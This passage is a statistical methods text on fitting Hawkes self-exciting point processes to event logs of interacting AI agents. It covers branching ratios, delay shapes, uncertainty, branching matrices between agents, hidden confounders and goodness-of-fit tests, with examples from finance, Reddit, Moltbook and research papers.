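The estimate of n also depends on the start of the curve. Filimonov and Sornette compared two power-law shapes with identical tails, one highest at zero delay and the other rising to a peak shortly afterwards. Fitting the peaked shape to data from the first shape overestimated n by 0.2 or more once the true value was above 0.3. Fitting the first shape to data from the peaked one underestimated n by at most about 0.07. Goodness-of-fit tests usually failed to reject the wrong shape when n was well below 1. A language model takes time to write a reply, so a density that starts at zero and rises to an early peak is realistic for agents. Laub and colleagues suggest the gamma density for such delayed effects.

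These choices were behind a dispute about financial markets. Filimonov and Sornette fitted exponential delays to price changes and estimated n at 0.7 to 0.8 for recent years. Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud used a power law and got a value close to 1, which Filimonov and Sornette attributed to biases, including the effect of long gaps. Hardiman and Bouchaud then showed that the count-based estimate, which assumes no particular shape for the delays, also approaches 1 as the windows grow longer. They add that this implies a critical market only if a Hawkes process describes the market exactly. Their result removes the objection about the assumed shape, but it doesn't rule out slow changes in the background rate. Any estimate of n for a group of agents should therefore be reported with the longest delay it includes.

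Neither of the first two shapes in the table suits a system where some replies come within seconds and others half an hour later. Suppose n is 0.6, half the replies have a mean delay of five seconds, and the rest come after about 30 minutes. The overall mean delay is about 15 minutes. An exponential with that mean predicts that a message initially raises the intensity by 2.4 per hour, but the fast replies alone raise it by 216 per hour. The best-fitting single exponential will therefore match the fast replies and leave most of the slow ones to be counted as background. In a log with five events per hour, the estimates would be about n = 0.3 and μ = 3.5 per hour, instead of the true values of 0.6 and 2 per hour. A power law can extend to half an hour, but it falls steadily and can't form a second peak there.

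A histogram can represent the distribution of delays without an assumed shape. The analyst divides the possible delays into bins, narrow for the first seconds and wider after that, and each EM repetition adds every parent–child probability to the bin for its delay. But Potter, Everett and colleagues (2025) say in *Hierarchical Temporal Point Process Modeling of Aggressive Behavior Onset* that stable estimates without an assumed shape require roughly 100,000 events.

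When the timer settings are known, adding a timer component to an exponential is more practical. If agents check their messages every 30 minutes on a fixed schedule, a message's waiting time is spread evenly between 0 and 30 minutes. If an agent sets a 30-minute timer when it reads a message, the component is a narrow peak at 30 minutes. The fit then estimates only the mean of the fast delays and the share of replies that are fast. Turns that a heartbeat would have started anyway should be left out, because one agent's successive heartbeats are also 30 minutes apart and a flexible density would treat each as a reaction to the one before.

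### Why μ and n trade off

At the best fit, according to Filimonov and Sornette, the estimates of μ and n always satisfy

μT + n Σ H(T − tᵢ) = N,

where N is the number of events in the log and H(T − tᵢ) is the share of event i's children expected before the log ends. The fitted numbers of background and triggered events must add up to the observed total, so a higher n requires a lower μ. A log with five events per hour is compatible with μ = 2 and n = 0.6, with μ = 2.5 and n = 0.5, or with μ = 1.5 and n = 0.7. Only the bunching of events can distinguish between these pairs.

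The equation also makes the search easier by removing one parameter, since it gives μ once n and the delay density are fixed. Filimonov and Sornette recommend searching over n, which lies between 0 and 1 in a steady process, rather than over μ.

If an event's parent occurred before the log began, the basic model counts the event as background, which raises the estimated background rate μ and lowers the estimated branching ratio n. To correct for this, Potter and colleagues add a term that lets the intensity start above μ and fall back at the rate β. The term works well when delays are short compared with the log. Filimonov and Sornette calculate that 5% of reactions take longer than 1.1 × 10⁷ seconds, or about four months, when delays follow a slowly decaying power law of the kind used for financial markets, with a shortest delay of one second. No correction at the start of a one-week log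 can recover parents from so far back.

### How certain the estimate is

Even with every parent recorded, an estimate of n from N events has a standard error of about √(n/N). For n = 0.6, this is 0.08 with 100 events and 0.02 with 1,000. Without recorded parents the error is larger, especially when cascades overlap in time. With 2,000 events in 100 four-hour windows, the count-based method has a standard error of about 0.04, compared with 0.017 for recorded parents. If the model is right, the standard error of a likelihood fit should lie between these figures, though the upper one is only a rough guide. A standard error of 0.04 gives a 95% interval for n of about 0.52 to 0.68, which implies a mean cascade size of 2.1 to 3.1 events. Halving the error takes four times as many events.

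One way to calculate an interval for n from a real log is to use the profile likelihood, which is the highest log-likelihood that any μ and β can reach for a given n. A 95% interval conventionally includes every n whose profile is within 1.92 of the maximum. For the three-event log, the interval runs from 0 to about 0.98 if β is fixed at 2, but includes every possible n if β may vary. This is because the data can't exclude any number of reactions that take far longer than five hours, since they would leave almost no trace in a five-hour log.

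The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus two standard errors, is less reliable because it assumes that the estimates follow a normal distribution, and in short logs they are often very skewed. Cavaliere, Lu and colleagues (2021, *Bootstrap Inference for Hawkes and General Point Processes*) found in simulations that such intervals can contain the true value much less often than their stated confidence level. A parametric bootstrap gives more reliable intervals. It simulates many new logs from the fitted model, refits the model to each and takes the interval from the spread of the estimates.

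Cavaliere and colleagues also propose a faster bootstrap. It keeps the intensity curve fitted to the original log and redraws only the event times, whereas in a full bootstrap the intensity of each simulated log depends on its own simulated events. The faster version performed particularly well in their simulations. They also applied bootstrap methods to tweets and retweets before and after a political announcement about COVID-19 in Denmark, and detected changes in the mean intensity and the decay rate that the standard method could miss.

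A Bayesian analysis combines the likelihood with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each parameter value was before the data were seen. This produces a posterior distribution for n, which gives any interval for n. The calculation method can affect the posterior slightly. *Approximation of bayesian Hawkes process models with Inlabru* (2022) compared two programs for earthquake models and found that one gave a posterior for the branching ratio with a slightly smaller variance and a higher peak value. In short logs, the prior matters far more than the calculation method, because the data may hardly change the prior.

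### Testing for any triggering at all

A Hawkes process with n = 0 is a Poisson process, so the Hawkes model's maximum likelihood can never be lower than the Poisson model's. The analyst has to decide whether the Hawkes model fits better by more than chance would explain. The usual test compares twice the gain in log-likelihood with a chi-squared distribution, but it is invalid here for two reasons.

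Since n can't be negative, n = 0 lies at the edge of the possible values. If the log contains no triggering, the best estimate of n will be exactly 0 in about half of all samples, as it was for the three events. For a fixed β, this lowers the 5% threshold for twice the gain from 3.84 to 2.71. When n = 0, β also has no effect, because every decay rate gives the same constant intensity. The standard theory that Cavaliere and colleagues set out requires different parameter values to give different intensities, so it does not cover this case. Searching over β also gives many chances to find a delay at which random events happen to bunch.

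Simulation avoids both problems. The analyst generates perhaps 1,000 Poisson logs at the observed rate, fits both models to each and records the gain. If fewer than 5% of the simulated gains are as large as the real one, independent arrivals at a constant rate are an unlikely explanation. This is not evidence against independent arrivals at a rate that changes during the day, unless the simulated logs include those changes.

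Another option is to compare how well the two models predict data they were not fitted to. Potter and colleagues did this for 429 observation sessions, using an approximation that avoids refitting the model for each session. Their Hawkes model had an expected log predictive density (higher is better) of about −7,380, with a standard error of about 460. A Poisson model that also gave each person a separate rate scored −9,893, with a standard error of about 610. The difference is clear evidence for a model with bunching.

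### When a few events draw most of the replies

The basic model gives every event the same expected number of children. Meagher and Friel (2025), in *Modelling superspreading dynamics and circadian rhythms in online discussion boards*, relax this assumption for the Reddit community r/ireland. They borrow the idea from epidemiology, where a few infected people often cause most new infections. Each post or comment has its own expected number of replies, drawn from a gamma distribution with mean m and shape ψ. The variance of the number of replies is then m + m²/ψ, compared with m in the Poisson case. When ψ is small, a few events draw many replies and most draw none. Posts and comments have separate values of m and ψ, and the reply rate also follows a daily cycle.

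Meagher and Friel fitted the model to 2,017 discussions from April 2019, containing 5,891 posts and comments. The mean number of direct replies was 0.65 for both posts and comments, and ψ was about 1.2 for posts and 7 for comments. The 20% of posts with the most expected replies accounted for 47–53% of all expected replies to posts, while 58–62% of posts received no replies. Expected replies were spread more evenly among comments. The top 20% of comments accounted for 29–34% of them, and 52–55% of comments received no replies, close to the 52% in a Poisson distribution with the same mean. The mean of 0.65 replies per comment is about five times the 0.13 in Eziz's Moltbook data.

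Allowing events to differ clearly improved the fit, but it hardly changed the mean number of replies per event, which was 0.66 in the simplest Hawkes model. It also didn't improve forecasts of how large a discussion would become. The evidence therefore supports the more complex model for describing how replies are distributed, but not for estimating n from these data. However, Meagher and Friel used Reddit's record of each comment's parent, and estimates from times alone could be more sensitive to differences between events. If n is 0.6 and every event has ψ = 1, the long-window ratio of variance to mean is 8.5 instead of 6.25, and the count-based formula gives n = 0.66.

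### Combining many short records

A system of agents may produce hundreds of short sessions, each with too few events to estimate its rates separately. Potter and colleagues had this problem in a study of 70 young people with autism in psychiatric hospitals. Over 497 hours, observers had recorded when each of 4,871 episodes of aggressive behaviour began. About a quarter of the episodes came from one participant, and 17 participants had none.

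The researchers fitted three versions of a Hawkes model with exponential delays. The pooled version gives everyone the same parameters, and the unpooled version fits each person separately. The hierarchical version gives each person their own μ, n and β but assumes they come from a common distribution. Estimates for people with few events are therefore close to the group average, while estimates for people with many events mostly reflect their own data.

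| Model | Average n | Uncertainty (±) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.899 | 0.015 |
| Hierarchical | 0.742 | 0.026 |
| Unpooled | 0.717 | 0.139 |

The pooled estimate implies 9.1 further events, direct and indirect, for each event, compared with 2.9 for the hierarchical one. This is probably because a single μ is too low for the most active people, so the pooled model attributes their ordinary activity to triggering. The pooled model has the smallest uncertainty but predicts worst, with an expected log predictive density of −7,640. Its narrow interval reflects the amount of data but leaves out the error from treating everyone as alike.

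Potter and colleagues support the difference with a t-test on 4,000 draws from each posterior. The test is uninformative because taking more draws would lower the p-value without adding any data. But the gap of 0.157 is about five times the combined uncertainty of the two estimates, and the difference in predictive accuracy supports the same conclusion.

The hierarchical and unpooled models predict about equally well, and their averages are close. Potter and colleagues attribute the similar averages largely to the prior, which had a median of about 0.87 for n. When they made the prior stronger or weaker, the unpooled estimates for participants with only one to three onsets changed substantially, but the hierarchical estimate of the group average stayed stable.

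Agent logs can be just as uneven. One Moltbook agent commented 1,002 times on a single post. If such a log is fitted with all agents pooled, the estimated branching ratio could reflect the habits of the busiest agents rather than the whole group. The hierarchical version reduces that risk, but its n still measures how events within one session or one agent's record trigger each other, not how agents trigger other agents.

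## Estimating which agents trigger which

A single branching ratio can't show whether agents prompt each other or each agent mostly prompts itself. The mutually exciting version of the Hawkes process, also from Hawkes's 1971 paper, keeps a separate series of events for each agent. The intensity for agent i is

λᵢ(t) = μᵢ + Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ Σₖ g(t − tⱼₖ).

Here μᵢ is agent i's background rate, tⱼₖ is the time of the k-th event at agent j (counting only events before t), and g is the delay density. Gᵢⱼ is the mean number of events at agent i that one event at agent j triggers directly. These numbers form the branching matrix G, which has a row for each responding agent and a column for each triggering agent. Laub and colleagues put the triggering agent first, so it helps to check the order before inferring influence from a published matrix.

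### Two agents

Suppose two agents have this branching matrix.

| | Triggered by one event at agent 1 | Triggered by one event at agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Events at agent 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Events at agent 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

A background event at agent 1 directly triggers 0.2 events at agent 1 and 0.4 at agent 2. Multiplying G by this pair of numbers gives the next generation, 0.24 events at agent 1 and 0.12 at agent 2. The sum over all generations is a geometric series of matrices,

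I + G + G² + G³ + … = (I − G)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix, which stands for the original event. In this example the inverse has the rows (1.73, 0.96) and (0.77, 1.54). Its first column shows that one background event at agent 1 leads in total to 1.73 events at agent 1, including itself, and 0.77 at agent 2. The cascade has 2.5 events on average, as in the single-series example with n = 0.6.

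Multiplying the same inverse by the background rates gives the mean total rates. If people send agent 1 two requests per hour and never write to agent 2, agent 1 produces 3.46 events per hour and agent 2 produces 1.54. Agent 2 therefore produces almost a third of the activity without any prompt from outside the system.

The spectral radius of G plays the role of the branching ratio. An eigenvalue of G is a factor by which G scales some nonzero vector, and the spectral radius is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues. The eigenvalues here solve (0.2 − x)(0.1 − x) = 0.5 × 0.4, which gives 0.6 and −0.3, so the spectral radius is 0.6. After enough generations, each one is about 0.6 times the size of the one before. The process is steady only if the spectral radius is below 1.

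### Prompting oneself and prompting others

If two agents never respond to each other, but each triggers 0.6 further events of its own per event, we again get a spectral radius of 0.6, a mean cascade of 2.5 events, and 60% of events triggered.

The diagonal entries of G measure how much each agent prompts itself. Only the off-diagonal entries, which measure how much agents prompt each other, show how much activity comes from interaction. In the first system, with two requests per hour to agent 1, there are five events per hour. Two are background events, 0.85 are triggered by the same agent, and 2.15 are triggered by the other agent. Interaction therefore directly accounts for 43% of the activity.

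The diagonal still affects stability, because self-triggering multiplies the events that another agent starts. One way to account for this is to treat an event and the agent's own follow-ups to it as one run. Dividing each off-diagonal entry by one minus the diagonal entry in its column gives the number of events that a whole run triggers at the other agent. In the example, this raises 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.56. The same step removes most of the distortion from a log of tool calls. In the earlier case of 20 calls per turn, each call triggered 0.95 calls by the same agent and 0.03 by others. Dividing 0.03 by 0.05 recovers the 0.6 turns by other agents that each turn triggered.

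Suppose both cross entries rise to 0.9 while the diagonal entries stay at 0.2 and 0.1. The spectral radius becomes 1.05, and some cascades will grow until a limit stops them. On its own, agent 1 would produce an average of 1.25 events per background event, including the background event itself, and agent 2 would produce 1.11. When the agents interact, the 1.25 events at agent 1 trigger an average of 1.125 events at agent 2. With their own follow-ups, these become 1.25 events, which trigger 1.125 new events at agent 1, more than the one event that started the round trip.

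Testing each agent alone cannot reveal this loop. A tester could estimate a cross entry by sending one agent typical messages from the other, but the result, 0.9, would also look safe because it is below 1. Stability depends on all the entries together. With these diagonal entries, the system becomes unstable once the product of the two cross entries exceeds 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, for example when both are above about 0.85.

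### Fitting the matrix for many agents

If the log records each event's parent, an analyst can estimate Gᵢⱼ by dividing the number of events at agent i with a parent at agent j by the number of events at agent j. With 100 events at agent 1, the entry of 0.4 has a standard error of about 0.06. If the log holds only times and agent names, the analyst can extend the single-series likelihood to several agents and use the EM method, summing the parent–child probabilities separately for each pair of agents. For a given delay density, the analyst can fit each row of G separately, because row i affects only the intensity of agent i.

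The number of entries grows with the square of the number of agents. Ten agents have 100 entries, 100 agents have 10,000, and Moltbook's two million agents would have four trillion. Bacry, Bompaire and colleagues (2015) say in *Sparse and low-rank multivariate Hawkes processes* that good estimates need hundreds of events for each pair, so a hundred agents would need millions of events. The six agents in *OpenLife* come close to this requirement, with about 290 messages per pair, although their behaviour changed during the recording.

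Analysts can reduce the number of free entries by making an assumption about the matrix. The table compares the options for 100 agents.

| Assumption | Entries or parameters to estimate | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | too few events per pair |
| Most entries are zero, but which ones is unknown | 10,000 candidates, most set to zero by the fit | weak links disappear and the others shrink |
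| A few hidden factors explain all links (low rank), here three | about 590 | unusual individual links disappear |
| Agents in the same group behave alike, here four roles | 16 | members may differ |
| Each agent can read only five known others | 600 | agents may use a channel missing from the list |

A sparsity penalty, or lasso, implements the assumption that most entries are zero. Fuchs-Kreiss, Mammen and Polonik (2025), in *Common Drivers in Sparsely Interacting Hawkes Processes*, choose each row to minimise

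(1/T) · [∫ λᵢ(t)² dt − 2 Σₖ λᵢ(tᵢₖ)] + 2ω Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ,

written here for a delay density with an area of 1. The part in square brackets measures misfit and is smallest, on average, when λᵢ is the true intensity. The last term charges for every bit of excitation, at a price set by ω. An entry stays above zero only if it improves the fit by more than it costs. When Fuchs-Kreiss and colleagues chose ω by cross-validation, which tests the fit on data left out of it, the estimated networks were too dense, with many small entries. They therefore added a step that sets small entries to zero.

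The penalty also shrinks the entries that remain, so the spectral radius of a penalised matrix tends to be too low. Refitting those entries without the penalty reduces this bias. Fuchs-Kreiss and colleagues allow only matrices whose rows each add up to less than 1. This guarantees a spectral radius below 1 whatever the data look like, so the fit cannot show that a system is unstable. The rule also excludes some stable systems. For example, if a coordinator sends 0.3 messages for each message from any of five specialists, each specialist sends 0.2 messages per message from the coordinator, and there are no other links, the coordinator's row adds up to 1.5 but the spectral radius is 0.55.

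Bacry and colleagues combine a sparsity penalty with one that favours low rank, and penalise an entry more heavily when the data about it are noisier. They tested this on simulated networks of 30 nodes in overlapping communities, with about 500,000 events in the longest runs, or roughly 550 per pair. The adjusted penalties produced fewer false links between communities and more accurate entries than uniform penalties did. But they gave the method the true delay functions and tuned each penalty's strength for the best score against the true matrix. Neither is possible with a real log, so these results are closer to an upper limit on accuracy.

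Grouping agents by role or by underlying model requires far less data, but it changes what the diagonal entries mean. The entry for "reviewers triggered by reviewers" mixes a reviewer's follow-ups to its own messages with its replies to other reviewers. Adding one self-triggering parameter per group separates the two.

The communication graph, which lists which agents can read whose output, is often known because the software controls delivery. The triggering estimates for pairs not in the graph can then be fixed at zero without losing accuracy, provided that the graph includes shared files and every other route by which one agent's output can reach another. If it leaves out a route, the fit will attribute the triggering along that route to the background rate or to other agents whose output the graph shows the triggered agent can read.

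### Unobserved agents and people

The effect of a missing participant depends on its position. Suppose each report from agent 1 prompts a manager, whose messages are not in the log, to send agent 2 half an instruction on average. If agent 2 acts once on each instruction, the fitted entry from agent 1 to agent 2 will be 0.5, even if agent 2 never reads anything agent 1 writes. This is the right total amount of triggering, but blocking messages between the two agents would not change that amount. Jin and Huang (2025), in *Causal Structure Learning in Hawkes Processes with Complex Latent Confounder Networks*, call such a participant an intermediate latent subprocess and note that the observed causes can absorb its effect.

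A hidden person who writes to both agents distorts the estimates more than one who writes to only one agent. If agent 1 answers within seconds and agent 2 within minutes, agent 2's events will regularly follow agent 1's, and the fit will tend to show a link from the faster agent to the slower one. If the hidden person writes to only one agent, the messages add to that agent's background rate and, if they come in bursts, also raise its diagonal entry.

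Jin and Huang try to detect hidden sources from the observed events alone. They divide time into short bins and show that, as the bins shrink, each agent's count becomes a weighted sum of earlier counts plus noise. If the observed agents include all of an agent's direct causes, the past counts of those causes should account for every correlation between that agent's current count and the other counts. This produces a recognisable pattern in the table of covariances. When no set of observed agents produces the pattern, Jin and Huang look for a hidden source, which they can locate only if enough observed agents show its effects. They report that the method worked on simulated and real data, and they recommend trying several bin widths to see whether the recovered links stay the same.

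Even with every agent in the log, a fitted entry shows only that events at one agent help predict events at another, given the rest of the model. Statisticians call this Granger causality. As Fuchs-Kreiss and colleagues explain, fitting the model essentially means finding pairs in which one user is typically active just before the other, and this indicates influence only if the model accounts for outside events that both react to. Their model therefore lets each user's background rate vary with recorded covariates, such as the local time or new news articles. For agents, the covariates could include task releases and heartbeat schedules, but the model can account only for common causes that someone has recorded.

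### HawkesRank: ranking nodes by activity

*HawkesRank* (Sornette, Luo and Lera, 2026) uses the model to rank the nodes of a network. A node's score is its intensity λᵢ(t), the sum of its own contribution, μᵢ(t), and the amplification it receives from past events. The paper shows that the long-run mean of this score equals Katz centrality, a standard measure that gives each node a starting score plus a share of the scores of nodes that influence it. Both are (I − G)⁻¹ times a vector, which contains the starting scores for Katz centrality and the background rates for the mean intensity.

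In the first two-agent system above, with two requests per hour to agent 1, the mean scores are 3.46 and 1.54. Agent 1's score consists of two events of its own contribution and 1.46 of amplification, while agent 2's is entirely amplification. In larger systems, a ranking by total activity can therefore differ greatly from one by own contribution. Neither ranking shows which agent triggers the most activity in other agents. An agent that replies to everyone but gets no replies could top the activity ranking without triggering any other agent. An analyst can find the agents that start the largest cascades by comparing the column sums of (I − G)⁻¹.

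Sornette and colleagues first tested the ranking in a simulation with ten nodes, a spectral radius of 0.6 and unequal background rates. They computed each node's true intensity over 200 time steps and compared the resulting ranking with four fixed rankings. The ranking by long-run Hawkes mean agreed with it best, followed by the ranking by Katz centrality with equal starting scores. At step 150 they raised the lowest background rate tenfold, making it the highest, and all four fixed rankings then agreed much less with the true-intensity ranking.

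The preprint's abstract says that HawkesRank "consistently outperforms" static measures, but this simulation can't support that claim. The reference ranking was based on HawkesRank's own intensity, calculated with the true parameters, so HawkesRank agreed with it by construction. In the version published in September 2026, Sornette and colleagues say the aim was to measure how much information fixed rankings lose, not to establish an absolute measure of ranking performance.

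They also fitted the model to the live chat of a YouTube video. The nodes were six emotions (joy, surprise, anger, disgust, fear and sadness), and an event was a message expressing one of them. The fitted matrix had large diagonal entries and strong links in both directions between anger and disgust. For comparison, they built a network from correlations between emotion counts in half-minute bins at a lag of one minute. In that network, joy was a leading source of every other emotion, and the results changed substantially with the bin width and lag.

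The Hawkes matrix is supported mainly by its plausibility, since joy is unlikely to cause fear, and not by a comparison with known influences between viewers. Its large diagonal entries don't show that viewers prompted themselves, because one viewer's joy may follow another's. The video is also a common shock, since a funny scene can make many viewers write at once. The split between the chat's own dynamics and reactions to the video is therefore only as accurate as the estimate of μᵢ(t).

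### HawkesLLM: choosing what each agent reads

*HawkesLLM* uses a fitted matrix to control a simulation in which language-model agents write news items. The researchers fitted the matrix to 248 English-language articles about the Artemis II space mission, sampled from roughly 10,500 and published over 11 days in April 2026. They sorted the outlets by hand into five groups (local television, mass-market, specialist science and technology, business and finance, and general news) and treated each group as a node. They estimated five background rates and 25 matrix entries, penalizing large entries and using the same exponential delay shape for all pairs of nodes.

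This is about ten events per pair, far below the hundreds that Bacry and colleagues recommend, and the estimates of stability vary accordingly.

| Data and delay shape | Mean delay | Spectral radius |
|---|---|---|
| All 248 articles, best exponential fit | 6 hours | 1.05 |
| All 248 articles, best exponential fit with a radius below 1 | 12 hours | 0.87 |
| First 198 articles, stable exponential fit | 6 hours | 0.85 |
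| All 248 articles, sum of three bell-shaped curves | not a single value | 0.68 |

The researchers rejected the fit with a radius of 1.05 because they needed a stable process for their simulation. With the same mean delay of six hours, leaving out the last 50 articles lowered the radius from 1.05 to 0.85, so we can't tell from the data whether the process is subcritical. Six hours was also the shortest mean delay they tried, and a shorter one might fit better. The researchers kept the background rates constant, although the mission gave all the outlets news to report at the same times. This probably inflated the entries.

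To generate an item, the program draws a time and a node from the fitted process. It then scores every node that has already written something. A node's score is the fitted excitation from that node to the chosen one, multiplied by the sum of the scored node's past events, each discounted for age. The program adds the latest text from each of up to three top-scoring nodes to the prompt and writes the scores, rescaled to sum to one, beside the texts. In one example, a local-television agent received its own group's last text with a weight of 0.81 and a general-news text with 0.19. Qwen2.5 writes for all five nodes, following a different style instruction for each.

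For the evaluation, the researchers fitted the process to the first 198 articles and generated items for the period covered by the other 50. They compared 62 generated items from three runs with real headlines from the same outlet group, nearly all within 12 hours of the generated item. They measured similarity as the cosine between numerical representations of the texts, where 1 means the same direction.

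| Texts placed in the prompt | Mean similarity | Similarity in the last fifth of each run |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the fitted matrix | 0.636 | 0.682 |
| The three most recent | 0.581 | 0.541 |
| Three at random | 0.621 | 0.594 |

The advantage over random selection is small on average and larger towards the end, but the last fifths contain only about a dozen items in total. In a separate comparison on a single run, showing the seven most recent texts gave a higher mean similarity than using the matrix (0.694 against 0.634), but a lower one at the end. The researchers call the results descriptive and note that the model that wrote the texts and the model that measured their similarity are from the same family.

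The test evaluates only the choice of prompt texts and doesn't evaluate the matrix entries. The matrix rule also takes at most one text per node and gives recent activity more weight, and either feature could explain the better scores. Repeating the runs with the matrix entries shuffled would show whether the fitted links matter. The simulation also doesn't show how agents trigger each other, because the process draws all the times and nodes without using what the agents have written.

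## Testing whether background arrivals are independent

HawkesLLM uses constant background rates, which may have made shared reactions to mission news look like triggering between outlets. Any fit of the basic Hawkes process has this risk because the process assumes that background events arrive independently. That assumption combines three claims, and each can fail while the others hold.

| Claim | How it can fail for agents | What to test |
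|---|---|---|
| Independence within an agent: its background events do not depend on each other | a heartbeat wakes the agent every 30 minutes, or a person sends requests in bursts | the gaps between that agent's background events |
| Independence between agents: one agent's background events do not depend on another's | a shared timer or a single news item makes several agents act at once | the background counts of several agents on a common clock |
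| Independence from past activity: background events do not depend on what the agents did earlier | a person reads an agent's report and sends a follow-up question | the times of people's requests, compared with the times of agents' outputs |

Heartbeats with unrelated starting times break independence within each agent but not between agents. The reverse happens if news items arrive as a Poisson process and each one immediately wakes the same two agents. Each agent's events then form a Poisson process, but the two agents always act at the same time.

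Moltbook has a shared cause of this kind. Agents that install Moltbook's add-on fetch an instruction file from the platform's server every 30 minutes and follow it, so an edit to that file can change the behaviour of many agents at about the same time. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) studied 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments, collected over 40 days, in *Form Without Function*. They found six changes to the platform's instructions in archived copies. They link three large shifts in activity, including a halving of daily posts after 1 March, to such changes.

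If background arrivals depend on past activity, n alone is not enough to predict the load from an additional request. Suppose each event triggers 0.6 others on average, and people respond to one event in ten with a new request that starts another turn. If the log records these follow-ups as background, n is 0.6 and the mean cascade has 2.5 events. But an additional request leads to 3.3 events on average, because the follow-ups start more cascades.

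### Events with a recorded origin

The simplest tests use logs that record what woke each agent. The analyst can then select the turns started by a person, a timer or an outside feed without fitting a model of triggering.

If an agent's background arrivals are independent, the gaps between them should follow an exponential distribution, and one gap should not predict the next. Exponential gaps have a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 1. If we count arrivals in equal time windows, the ratio of the counts' variance to their mean should also be close to 1. With k windows, the standard error of this ratio is about √(2/k). For 400 hourly windows that is 0.07, so a ratio of 1.3 would be clear evidence of bunching.

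Testing each agent separately is important because merging their events can hide regular timing. If 100 agents have 30-minute timers that started at random moments, their merged events have a variance-to-mean ratio of 0.97 in one-minute windows, which looks almost exactly like a Poisson process. In 30-minute windows, however, the count is always 100 and the ratio is 0.

If the arrival rate changes with the hour of the day, the analyst can estimate the usual rate for each hour and rescale time so that one event is expected per unit of rescaled time. Any bunching that remains needs another explanation.

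To test whether people's requests are independent of past activity, the analyst can count the requests in the ten minutes after each agent output, then repeat the count with the requests shifted by whole days. The shift preserves the daily pattern but breaks any link between particular outputs and requests. A higher count in the real data suggests that people react to what agents write. The count could also be higher because people send requests in bursts, and an agent may answer the first request just before the person sends a second one they had planned anyway. Delaying some outputs at random would distinguish between these explanations.

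### Residuals of the fitted model

If the log holds only times, the analyst has to test the background arrivals and the triggering together. The standard method uses the integrated intensity,

Λ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ λ(s) ds.

The integrated intensity Λ(t) acts as a clock that runs faster when the model's predicted event rate is higher. With μ = 2 per hour, n = 0.6 and a mean delay of five minutes, the clock advances by 0.55 in the five minutes after an isolated event, but by only 0.17 in five minutes with no recent events. *Hawkes Processes* gives the theorem behind the test. If λ is the true intensity, the transformed times Λ(t₁), Λ(t₂) and so on form a Poisson process with rate 1. The gaps between them, called residuals, are then independent and exponential with mean 1.

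The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a common way to test the shape of the distribution of gaps. Its statistic D is the largest difference between the observed and expected share of gaps below any given length. *State-dependent Hawkes processes and their application to limit order book modelling* (2018) recommends plotting observed against expected quantiles for each type of event, and using a correlogram to check whether residuals predict later ones. For a group of agents, this means examining each agent's residuals separately.

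The theorem requires the true intensity, but the analyst has only an estimate fitted to the same log. The expected and observed totals match at the best fit, so the average residual is almost exactly 1 even if the model is wrong. Fitting the other parameters removes further discrepancies. The residuals therefore look better than they should, so the usual thresholds are too lenient. For a Poisson process with an estimated rate, the 5% threshold for D should be about 1.1/√N, but the standard table gives 1.36/√N. With the standard threshold, the test rejects a true Poisson model in fewer than 1% of cases and misses many false models.

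Kling and Vetter (2024), in *On goodness-of-fit testing for self-exciting point processes*, correct this with a parametric bootstrap:

1. Fit the model to the log, calculate the residuals and measure their distance from the exponential distribution.
2. Simulate many logs from the fitted model.
3. Refit the model to each simulated log, and calculate its residuals and distance using its own estimates.
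4. Take as the p-value the share of simulated distances that are at least as large as the real one.

Fitting a model to a log makes the model match that log more closely, so refitting it to each simulated log makes the comparison with the real log fair. In simulations with Poisson processes, this test rejected true models at close to the intended 5% rate with as few as 30 expected events, while the uncorrected test rarely rejected them. The results for Hawkes processes were similar, although Kling and Vetter's proof that the method works covers only Poisson processes with a constant or varying rate.

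They also applied both tests to volcanic eruptions around the Pacific. For sites outside the tropics, the uncorrected test gave p = 0.42 for a Poisson process, which showed no sign of bunching, but the bootstrap gave p = 0.03. A Hawkes process fitted the same eruptions well (p = 0.80).

Fitting the model to one part of the log and testing it on another does not solve the problem. According to *Hawkes Processes with Variable Length Memory* (2025), p-values tend to be too high when the same events are used for fitting and testing, but too low when the test uses an independent sample. In an independent sample, errors in the estimates look like faults in the model. *Testing procedures based on maximum likelihood estimation for Marked Hawkes processes* (2024) shows both biases in simulations and corrects them by resampling. The 2025 paper's version transforms many separate records, joins a random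 subset of them and tests the result. This could suit a system that produces hundreds of short sessions.

For a single long log, Baars, Can and Laeven (2025), in *Asymptotically distribution-free goodness-of-fit testing for point processes*, offer a correction that needs no simulation. They track the difference between the observed and expected number of events over the log. With the true parameters, this difference would behave like a random walk, but estimating the parameters adds a straight-line drift with a random slope. Their method removes the drift, divides the rest into pieces and tests whether the changes are independent and normally distributed. When they applied it to earthquakes, a standard aftershock model fitted less well than the uncorrected tests had indicated. The method can also test several series together, checking that their changes are uncorrelated, so it could reveal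 a shock common to several agents. The proof assumes a steady process, so it doesn't cover logs from a system that is still growing.

Even a corrected residual test is a weak check on the background arrivals. Wheatley and colleagues simulated Hawkes processes with n = 0.6 and Weibull-distributed gaps between background events. The Weibull shape parameter κ is 1 for exponential gaps, below 1 for bunched arrivals and above 1 for regular ones. The researchers then fitted a Hawkes model with Poisson background arrivals and checked how often two tests rejected it at the 5% level. One of these, the likelihood ratio test, compares the Poisson model's fit with that of a model that allows Weibull gaps. The table gives the results for logs of 1,000 events, about 400 of them background.

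| Background arrivals | Rejected by the residual test | Rejected by the likelihood ratio test |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly bunched (κ = 0.5) | 46% | 100% |
| Moderately bunched (κ = 0.75) | 6% | 90% |
| Poisson (κ = 1) | 5% | 5% |
| Moderately regular (κ = 1.25) | 14% | 65% |
| More regular (κ = 1.5) | 22% | 100% |

The residual test detected moderate bunching hardly more often than it rejected the correct model. It missed the bunching mainly because it checks for any kind of misfit, and most of these events were triggered in the way the model assumed. Leniency was not the main reason, since the test rejected the correct model about as often as it should. An analyst who suspects a particular kind of dependence should therefore fit a model that includes it and compare that model with the original.

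### Drawing likely background events

The analyst can also sample a set of background events by keeping each event with its background probability from the EM method, μ/λ(tᵢ), then measure the set's variance-to-mean ratio and average the ratio over many samples. Seismologists call this kind of sampling stochastic declustering. It is better than keeping every event with a probability above one half, because that rule would discard all background events that fall within a busy period.

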